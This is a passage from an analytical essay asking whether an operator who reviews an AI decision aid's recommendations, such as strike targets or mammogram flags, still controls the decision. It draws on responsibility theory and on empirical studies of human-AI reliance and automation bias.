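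The lamps are easy to exclude because, unlike the aid, they do not take in facts about the building and turn them into a conclusion. But a laboratory that analyses a blood sample also turns facts into a conclusion, and the doctor who receives the result still makes her own diagnosis. The joint view therefore requires both that the system combines considerations that bear on the decision and that the operator does not weigh them again. Whether this is true depends on how the system is used, so the same APACHE score could be part of what decides in one ward and an input in the next.

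### How well the pair responds

If operator and system do form one mechanism, experiments on accuracy suggest that it may respond to reasons less well than the better of the two would alone. Accuracy is only part of responsiveness to reasons, but a mechanism that often gets the facts wrong will miss many of the reasons that depend on them.

Researchers call a human-AI pair complementary if it has a lower error on a set of cases than either member alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the interaction as a single process whose record can give a patient or a regulator reason to accept its results. They still hold the human accountable for the final decision, so one can assess the pair's reliability as a whole without making the AI accountable too.

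Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reports differences in average scores as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The pairs beat both when the human was better alone (0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (−0.54).

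Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and people working with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people working with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. Lackey's policy of occasionally overruling the machine depends on this skill. People lacked it in the hotel task, and would have done better to follow Raz's advice and defer every time.

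These experiments mostly used AI from before the current generation, and their design may have put people at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions that told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs tended to beat the better of the two working alone when people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI (0.30, though the estimate was uncertain enough to include no gain), but did clearly worse when people received explanations without feedback (−0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them may explain the result.

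Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Pairs again did better than humans alone (0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (−0.35). The results varied widely, and pairs tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. With the targeting aid, the software might count vehicles while the reviewer looks for signs of families, and neither would judge the whole building alone.

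## How could one tell which it is in a given case?

The joint view fits only where the reviewer does not weigh the case again after the software has assessed it. An experimenter can test this by changing what the screen shows, since a reviewer who weighs the evidence would then act differently from one who doesn't. Watching reviewers work is not enough, because they look at a screen and press a key either way.

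Experiments of this kind suit Fischer and Ravizza's theory because it also relies on what would have happened in other circumstances. Fischer adds that these circumstances matter only because they help describe the process that actually led to the act. Similarly, a glass is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it, even if nobody ever does.

### Two tests

One test is to keep the recommendation the same and change what the reviewer can see. Suppose the screen always labels the building a command post and recommends a strike. In some versions the picture shows aerials and a guarded gate, and in others it shows washing on the balconies or children at the door. If the reviewer refuses whenever she sees washing or children, she is weighing the recommendation against the picture. If she approves every version, the picture makes no difference to her, and she seems to be treating the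 recommendation as pre-emptive.

A single refusal proves little, because nearly every operator would refuse some recommendation, such as a strike on her own barracks. The experimenter should therefore vary many facts, from obvious to subtle, and check whether the refusals form an understandable pattern. These facts should include the kind that mattered in the case under investigation. Otherwise the operator might pass the test and still overlook that kind of fact, like Tony, who recognised everyone's pain except that of the person he slapped.

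The other test is to reverse the recommendation while keeping the facts the same. The reviewer sees the same picture, but the screen now labels the building a home and advises against a strike. If she changes her decision, the recommendation made a difference to it, and if she still wants to strike, the picture was enough for her.

An operator whose decisions change both when the picture changes and when the recommendation is reversed is using the recommendation as one reason among several, as the input view holds. If she ignores every change in the picture but follows every reversal, she fits the joint view, because only the software is responding to the building. If her decisions change only with the picture, the aid has no effect on them and there is little to dispute. If they change with neither, she may be approving strikes for a reason unrelated to the building, such as a quota.

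These patterns are good evidence, but they don't settle the philosophical question. Inputs are supposed to change decisions, as a blood test may change a doctor's. So a reversal shows that the recommendation had influence, which both views accept.

The test of changing the facts has a different weakness, which is that it covers only facts the operator can see. The careful reviewer in the opening example would pass it easily, but she and her aid would fail together if the experimenter changed the building itself without controlling what the screen showed. To choose between these two versions of the test, we must already know whether the mechanism includes the aid.

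Either test may also change the process it is meant to examine. Suppose a reviewer routinely approves whatever the aid recommends, but studies the picture herself when it advises against a strike. In the case being tested, the aid recommended a strike and she approved it without looking. If we reverse the recommendation, she studies the picture and may approve the strike anyway. Her decision would then be the same, even though the aid's recommendation determined it the first time. Similarly, adding a school bus to the picture might make her stop and deliberate. If she then refused, that would show how she deliberates, but not whether her routine responds to reasons.

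Another difficulty is that, as Lackey points out, a person who always follows an expert may still be weighing. To tell her from someone who never weighs, we need evidence of what the operator did, such as whether she opened the picture. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gathered some evidence of this kind by measuring separately how often people followed an AI's advice, used its explanations and used the underlying evidence. People who reported relying more on the AI tended to agree with it more often (a moderate correlation of 0.425) and to use the evidence less.

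### Two reviewers who agree equally often

Staged tests are not always possible, so an investigator may have to work from an operator's past decisions. Her rate of agreement with the aid, the obvious figure to look up, can be badly misleading. Suppose an aid recommends 1,000 sites as targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. Two reviewers each go through the whole list with the same pictures.

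| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid sites rejected | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Valid sites rejected | 5 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Sites approved | 950 | 950 |
| Invalid sites among those approved | 55 | 95 |

One in ten of the sites on the aid's list is invalid. Both reviewers approve 95 per cent of the recommendations, but Reviewer A rejects 45 per cent of the invalid sites and about half of one per cent of the valid ones, while Reviewer B rejects 5 per cent of each. Reviewer B could have got the same result by rejecting one site in twenty at random, and one in ten of the sites she approves is still invalid. Among the sites Reviewer A approves, the proportion falls to about one in seventeen.

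The aid recommended every site on the list, so these records are a rough version of the test that holds the recommendation fixed and changes the facts. Reviewer A's decisions vary with the facts and Reviewer B's don't, yet their agreement rates are identical. So if an army reported a 95 per cent approval rate, we couldn't tell from that figure whether its reviewers respond to reasons or just approve whatever the aid recommends.

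The fuller figures are limited too, because they depend on somebody finding out later which sites were valid, and that may be hard for a site nobody struck. They also don't show which invalid sites Reviewer A missed. If she caught 45 empty warehouses and missed 55 blocks of flats, she is failing to spot the most important reason to reject a site, which is that people live there.

The figures also don't show that Reviewer B was deferring to the aid. She may have studied every picture for twenty minutes and applied a useless rule, such as rejecting buildings with flat roofs. That would be bad deliberation, but it would still be her own, and the input view would describe it well enough. If she rejected some sites on a whim and approved the rest because the aid had recommended them, the joint view would fit better, since only the aid would have sorted valid sites from invalid ones. Reversing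 some of the recommendations would help distinguish these cases, because a reviewer who relies on roofs would mostly make the same decisions.

### Switching and staying for the right reasons

Researchers who study reliance on AI have met the same problem. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that when a person ends up agreeing with correct advice, we can't tell whether the advice changed her mind or only confirmed what she already thought. They therefore ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

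- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person's initial answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which her initial answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept it.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to trust the AI would score 1 on each. The calculation leaves out cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) similarly distinguishes how often people agree with an AI from how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing.

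The approvals in the table are not enough to calculate either rate for the two reviewers. Suppose Reviewer B had judged the sites before seeing the recommendations. She might have correctly identified 60 of the invalid sites and then followed the aid in approving 55 of them, which would make her relative self-reliance 5 in 60, or about 8 per cent. Or she might have identified only five and rejected all five despite the aid, which would make her relative self-reliance 100 per cent. Both histories end with the same five rejections, but only in the first did she see reasons to reject many more sites and give them up because of the aid.

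Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 30 per cent and relative self-reliance was 72 per cent. With highlighting, they were 39 and 69 per cent, and only the rise in AI reliance was statistically significant.

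Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because when the advice was correct and people disagreed with it, they switched only 30 per cent of the time and kept their own wrong answer the other 70 per cent. They seem to have been more stubborn than discerning, since they kept their answers almost equally often whether they were right or wrong, much as Reviewer B rejects valid and invalid sites at the same rate. With the highlighting, they were slightly more discerning, keeping 69 per cent of their right answers and 61 per cent of their wrong ones.

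The two rates are therefore useful only together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people correctly switched to the AI's answer more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed influential features. But people who saw examples also correctly kept their own answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Either result alone would make the examples look clearly good or clearly bad.

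A single combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the AI more often overall, and the increase did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. If an aid is usually right, people who follow it more will score better even if they are no better at telling when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, concludes that there has been little research on how valid they are across fields.

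Asking for an initial answer has another drawback as a way of choosing between the input view and the joint view. It makes the operator form her own opinion, which a deferential operator doesn't do at work. An army that tested its reviewers this way might find that they weigh evidence well, even if they never do so on the job.

### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, asked how much of what happens comes from the operator rather than the machine. This is a separate question from whether the operator's decisions were right.

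Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If *X* is the operator's choice and each option *x* has probability *p(x)*, the entropy of her choice is

*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something that never varies. Let *Y* be the aid's classification, such as "target" or "not a target". Then *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains about her choice once we know what the aid displayed, and *H(X,Y)* is the entropy of the two taken together. For an aid that sorts cases into two classes and an operator who has the final say, the human share of responsibility is

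*Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)*

The share is 0 if the aid's classification always determines the operator's choice, and 1 if her choice is statistically independent of it. The share is close to a statistical version of the test that reverses the recommendation, since it measures how much decisions change when recommendations do.

The formula uses only the numbers of approvals and rejections under each recommendation, which are the same for Reviewers A and B. It does not take into account whether a site was valid. On the list of 1,000 sites, the aid's classification never varies, so it removes no uncertainty about either reviewer's choices and both have a share of 1. This is an odd result for people who approve 95 per cent of what they see, but it arises because the list leaves out the sites that the aid did not recommend. If we add 1,000 of those and both reviewers reject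 them all, the entropy of each reviewer's choices becomes 0.998 bits, of which 0.143 remain once we know the classification. Both reviewers then have a share of about 14 per cent.

The model's general formula also includes the aid's internal measurements and calculations, which might distinguish the two reviewers. For example, if Reviewer A mostly rejected sites where the aid's confidence was low, her choices would be easier to predict from the aid's workings, and her share would be smaller. But the formula would still measure how predictable her choices were, not whether she was right.

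This isn't a mistake in the model, because Douer and Meyer set out to measure causal responsibility. They assume that meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal share in the outcome. That may well be true, but Reviewer B's case shows that a causal share isn't enough, since her decisions changed the outcome for 50 sites without improving the list.

A small human share need not be a fault either. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that identifies targets, and assume the operator makes the best use of all her information. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent, because it is sensible for her to defer. Douer and Meyer conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop may be futile.

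*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared these ideal shares with what people do. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle, which tended to be taller if the item was defective, and a red or green square from a classification system. For half the students, the rectangle's height made good and defective items fairly easy to tell apart, while for the others the heights overlapped heavily. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69 per cent of the time and one that was right 87 per cent of the time.

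Students with the easier rectangles had a share of 85 per cent when they used the weaker system, close to the ideal of 87, and 60 per cent when they used the better one, against an ideal of 47. Students with the harder rectangles had 77 per cent with the weaker system, against an ideal of 69, and 46 per cent with the better one, against an ideal of 12. This last group overestimated their own judgement, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. In a second experiment, 30 students in the same position had a share of 43 per cent. These results show that people can make decisions worse by contributing more to them, but most of the participants were engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital or a military headquarters.

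Asking operators how much they contributed may not give reliable answers. The students' average ratings of their own contribution closely followed their measured shares, but the ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. An operator who is wrong about how good her aid is might therefore misjudge her own contribution.

### A single decision

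An average over many decisions doesn't show what happened in any one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two other measures for single decisions. The first compares what the operator should have believed given all her information with what she should have believed from the system alone and from her own observations alone. The closer the belief based on all her information is to the one based on her own observations, the larger her share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable her action was, given what she should have believed on all her information and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

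In their example, a system raises an alarm that, taken alone, would make a real problem 72 per cent likely. The operator's own observation, taken alone, would make it 1 per cent likely. Together they make it 8 per cent likely. She ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. By these measures, she contributed 79 per cent of the information behind the decision, and her action was entirely reasonable despite the bad outcome.

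The measure of reasonableness comes closer to measuring responsiveness than the entropy formula does, but it assumes the input view. It treats the system's output as part of the operator's information and assesses whether she acted sensibly on it. The reviewer who approved the strike on the block of flats might get the highest score, because she had a usually reliable recommendation and a picture that showed nothing wrong. Someone who holds the joint view would want to know how well the whole process responded to the families in the building, which the reviewer's score does not measure.

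Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to methods that assign more blame to whoever contributed more to an outcome. They ask instead whether a bad outcome would also have happened if a human had decided without the AI. This is a good way to find out whether the AI did harm, but it doesn't identify which parts of the actual process made the decision. A reviewer working without the AI might spend an hour on each building and call a colleague, which would be a different process from the one that produced the outcome.

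### Is there a sharp boundary?

These measures all come in degrees, but the boundary between an input and a part of what decides might still be sharp, just as water freezes at a particular point although temperature varies smoothly. Fischer and Ravizza say they mainly wanted to separate people who are morally responsible from those who are not. They add that a closer look at which reasons someone can recognise and act on might support finer judgements of praise and blame.

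A sharp boundary between a decision aid that informs a reviewer and one that is part of what decides is hard to find. Suppose an aid recommends sites to bomb, and nine in ten are command posts while the rest are homes. A reviewer who thinks bombing a home and sparing a command post are equally bad should refuse once she sees signs that are more than nine times as likely at a home as at a command post. If she thinks bombing a home is worse, she should refuse on weaker signs. Other reviewers might refuse only when the signs are a hundred times as likely, or ten thousand times as likely, and another might never refuse. The reviewer who never refuses has stopped weighing the evidence, but in practice she hardly differs from the one whose threshold is ten thousand, and no step along the way looks like the point at which the aid became part of what decides.

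Douer and Meyer's students can be placed on a similar scale. Each student called an item defective only if its rectangle reached a certain height, which could depend on the colour of the square. A student who used the same height for both colours was ignoring the system, while one who always obeyed it would have judged by colour alone. Students with the harder rectangles and the better system should have set the two heights 3.9 standard deviations apart. On average they set them 2.0 apart, which puts them somewhere between ignoring the system and obeying it.

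The answer may be clearer for a particular decision than for an operator's general practice. If the reviewer never opened the picture, she did not weigh it, even if she studied others carefully. Many operators probably examine the difficult cases and approve the rest with little scrutiny, so the answer may change from one building to the next. An investigator would have to find out how she handled the building that was bombed, and her record on other buildings would be only indirect evidence.

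## What does automation bias change?

An operator who approves most cases with little scrutiny will sometimes approve a mistake that the evidence on her screen would have exposed. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. For example, she might approve a strike on a block of flats that the software labels a command post, even though the picture shows washing on the balconies. In an error of omission, she misses something because the software did not flag it. She might not check the balconies, for instance, because software meant to warn her about civilians gave no warning.

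A reviewer could make either error by deliberating badly, which fits the input view, or by deferring to the aid instead of deliberating, which fits the joint view.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half had the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

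In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent and the very experienced 45.5 per cent.

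These are large differences, but they don't show how much harm the suggestions did. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made this comparison with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

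People sometimes defer less to software than to each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers of breast scans had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong first reading if that reading came from an AI rather than a human. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI first readings than with human ones (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

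*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military judgements, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew little about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, so the results mainly show who is open to AI advice.

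In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets had received training in the use of AI, but the study can't show that the training caused the difference.

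Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because the number of trials is about what it would be if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

### Missing what the aid does not flag

The aircraft experiments could not test for omissions, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to change their answers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested for them in *Automation bias in action* (2026), with ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median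 reader found 71 per cent of these cancers without the tool and 39 per cent with it.

On another 14 mammograms, the tool wrongly marked something in a healthy breast as suspicious. The share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it, whereas errors of commission should have led to more false alarms. Readers may have treated the marks sceptically but found the absence of marks reassuring. Or they may have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain both results. The study can't rule this out, because every reader did the unaided round first.

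The researchers advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But a more sensitive tool would probably mark more areas. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

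Directing people's attention can also help them. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a separate eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged, looked less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. This shift in attention helps when the AI is right, but it can also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer outside those areas.

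### Advice from language models

Language models can give reasons for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

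Physicians who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations appeared in only half of the cases, so the difference on those cases may have been about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

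Shaw and Nave (2026) did include such a group in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their puzzles had tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty.

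When people consulted the faulty assistant, they gave its wrong answer about 80 per cent of the time. It did not mislead all of them, since many would have given that tempting answer anyway. Suppose that those who consulted it were as good at the puzzles as the people working alone. Then about 46 of every 100 answers would have been right without the assistant, but at most 20 were right with it. If so, the assistant turned at least 26 right answers into wrong ones, and up to 54 of the 80 answers that matched the assistant's would have been wrong without it.

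Both studies used GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the researchers planted these mistakes deliberately, so the results mainly show how people respond to a wrong answer.

### Deliberating badly or not deliberating

Suppose the reviewer approves the strike even though she could have seen the washing. On the poor-performance reading, she deliberated in the ordinary way but did it badly, as she might if she were tired. On the different-mechanism reading, she approved the strike out of a habit of deferring to the aid and never deliberated about the building.

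Shaw and Nave favor something like the different-mechanism reading. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the person "no longer constructs an answer". They contrast this with using a calculator for one step of a problem and reasoning through the rest. But their main evidence is that people gave the assistant's answer, and someone who thought about its explanation and found it convincing would have given the same answer.

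Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of weak reactivity supports the poor-performance reading, because most people in these experiments seem to meet it. An operator meets it if they would overrule the aid for a good reason in at least one possible situation. Even the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating in about a fifth of the cases where the aid's suggestion was wrong.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, gives stronger evidence. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the faulty answers they received, while the others rejected 20.0 per cent. Small rewards and feedback would not have made this difference if the urge to accept the assistant's answers were irresistible. If people could have overruled the assistant but didn't take the trouble, their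 mistakes look like ordinary carelessness.

The same experiment can also support the different-mechanism reading. Participants without rewards or feedback rejected 20.0 per cent of faulty answers and 12.4 per cent of accurate ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They were rather like Reviewer B, who rejected valid and invalid sites at the same rate. Participants with rewards and feedback rejected 42.3 per cent of faulty answers and 7.8 per cent of accurate ones, which is closer to Reviewer A. The rewards and feedback may have made people deliberate harder, or start deliberating when they would otherwise have deferred. If people overrule the assistant only once they have started deliberating, their overruling doesn't show that the habit of deferring can react to anything.

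What people fail to notice better supports the different-mechanism reading. The mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study found most of the 14 cancers when they worked alone, but missed most of them when they used a tool that failed to mark them. The readers and the images were the same, so the readers could usually recognise the signs of cancer through their own deliberation. Because the process they used in the second round regularly missed those signs, it seems to have been a different one. A reader who notices signs of cancer only where software has marked them does show the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require, but the pattern comes from the software.

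A defender of the poor-performance reading could reply that the absence of a mark is also evidence. Suppose a reader sees a faint shadow and, without the tool, would put the chance of cancer at 20 per cent. She knows the tool marks 90 per cent of cancers and 20 per cent of healthy breasts. If it marks nothing, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and she may sensibly decide not to call the patient back. She would then miss more of the cancers that the tool misses than she would without it, even though she had weighed the evidence carefully.

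The eye-tracking suggests that the readers still examined the images. On the cancers that the tool missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. The difference was statistically significant, but it seems too small to explain by itself the fall in detection from 71 to 39 per cent. The readers seem to have looked at similar images in much the same way but drawn different conclusions. This supports the poor-performance interpretation better than the fall in detection alone does, but it isn't conclusive, because people can look at an image without taking much in.

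An operator may also notice that something is wrong and go along with it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. If their lower trust means they had some sense of the problem, they were receptive to a reason but failed to react to it. Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, someone can fail in this way and still have control, so the participants would probably still be responsible for what they accepted. A reviewer who, like Tony, regularly fails to see a whole class of reasons is less likely to meet the theory's standard for control.

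Automation bias may also affect ownership, which requires the agent's view of herself to rest on evidence. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the assistant were more confident in their answers than people working alone (77.0 against 65.3 per cent), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they received more faulty answers. A person who defers without realising how often she is misled can hardly have an accurate view of the process that produces her actions.

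### Making people judge first

One remedy is to make the operator record her own judgement before she sees the aid's. She then has to deliberate at least once, and she will know when she disagrees with the aid.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this order with 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some clinicians diagnosed written cases before seeing the AI's analysis, while others saw the analysis first. Those who diagnosed first scored 75 per cent before seeing the analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent. The difference between 82 and 85 per cent was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

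Clinicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, than those who judged the case first. Judging first may also have taken longer, at 723 seconds per case against 631, in an analysis that excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. The difference was smaller and not significant when the researchers included everyone.

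Clinicians who judged first also influenced the AI, since they entered their diagnoses before it produced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3 per cent when the AI did. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation may be seeing her own opinion repeated. Designers could avoid this by hiding her diagnoses from the AI until it has finished its analysis.

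We can't tell from these results whether judging first prevents automation bias. The AI in this trial was usually right, scoring 87 per cent by itself, so clinicians who relied on it more would tend to do better. To test whether judging first protects people from bad advice, researchers would have to give them some. The aircraft experiments did so, and people still switched to wrong answers after committing to right ones. But everyone in those experiments judged first, so we don't know how many would have followed the wrong advice if they hadn't.

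### Planting known errors

Another remedy is to mix deliberate mistakes into an aid's recommendations and see whether the operator catches them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends training clinicians in simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, but it does not report a trial of this training. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial saw planted errors only in a test after their training had ended.

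Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some reason for optimism. Participants who received rewards and feedback caught twice as many faulty answers and followed accurate ones slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the assistant. In a hospital or a military headquarters, it may take months to find out whether a decision was right, but operators can get immediate feedback on a planted error because somebody already knows the answer. However, the experiment combined feedback with money, so it doesn't show what feedback would achieve alone. Even with both, people followed 58 per cent of the faulty answers.

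Planting errors during real work creates its own problems. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, she will meet a real error about once every 20 working days. If her superiors plant one error a day, she will meet about 20 planted errors for every real one. She might stay alert, or she might become good at spotting the kind of error her superiors think to plant. Somebody must also make sure that no planted error leads to a real strike or a real prescription.

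### More reliable aids

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), argue that the danger grows as aids become more reliable. People watch an erratic machine closely, but they relax when one is nearly always right and then miss its rare failures. Experiments on older automation support this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with those whose accuracy varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

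Better aids can lead to fewer bad decisions even if they make operators more complacent. Suppose an aid makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and the operator catches 6, so 4 get through. A better aid makes only 2 mistakes in 100, but the operator has become so complacent that she catches neither, so 2 get through. Total harm would rise only if people also used the better aid for many more cases, or for cases where mistakes do more harm. But complacency does make any particular mistake more likely to get through, and it widens the gap between the protection a human check seems to offer and the protection it provides.

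The operator was still sorting good recommendations from bad ones when she used the weaker aid, but with the better aid only the software sorts them. Her job description and her power to refuse are unchanged. Even so, the improvement in the software's accuracy may have been enough to make it part of what decides, which would support the joint view over the input view in this case.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, except in special circumstances, people should not use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. They think the most promising remedy is to divide the work, so that the software handles the parts it does very well and people handle the rest. If the aid gave no verdict on whether families were present, a reviewer would have to look for signs of them herself and could not defer to it. She could still miss the washing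 on the balconies, but the lack of a warning from the aid would no longer be a reason to stop looking.

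## What changes when the system's reasons are hidden?

A reviewer who checks the balconies herself may still not know what to do when she and her decision aid disagree. Suppose she thinks the building is a home, and the aid labels it a command post. If the aid relied on three trucks that she knows were delivering food, she should discount the label. If it relied on an intercepted call that she hasn't heard, perhaps she should trust it over her own impression. The screen shows only the label, so she can't tell which evidence the aid used.

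In this case, she doesn't know the grounds for the recommendation. An operator may also not know how reliable the system is in general, or what value judgements its designers built into it. Any of these can be missing without the others. A reviewer could know that the aid gets 90 buildings in 100 right but not know why it picked this one. She could also read a full list of its grounds without knowing how often such grounds lead to a wrong recommendation.

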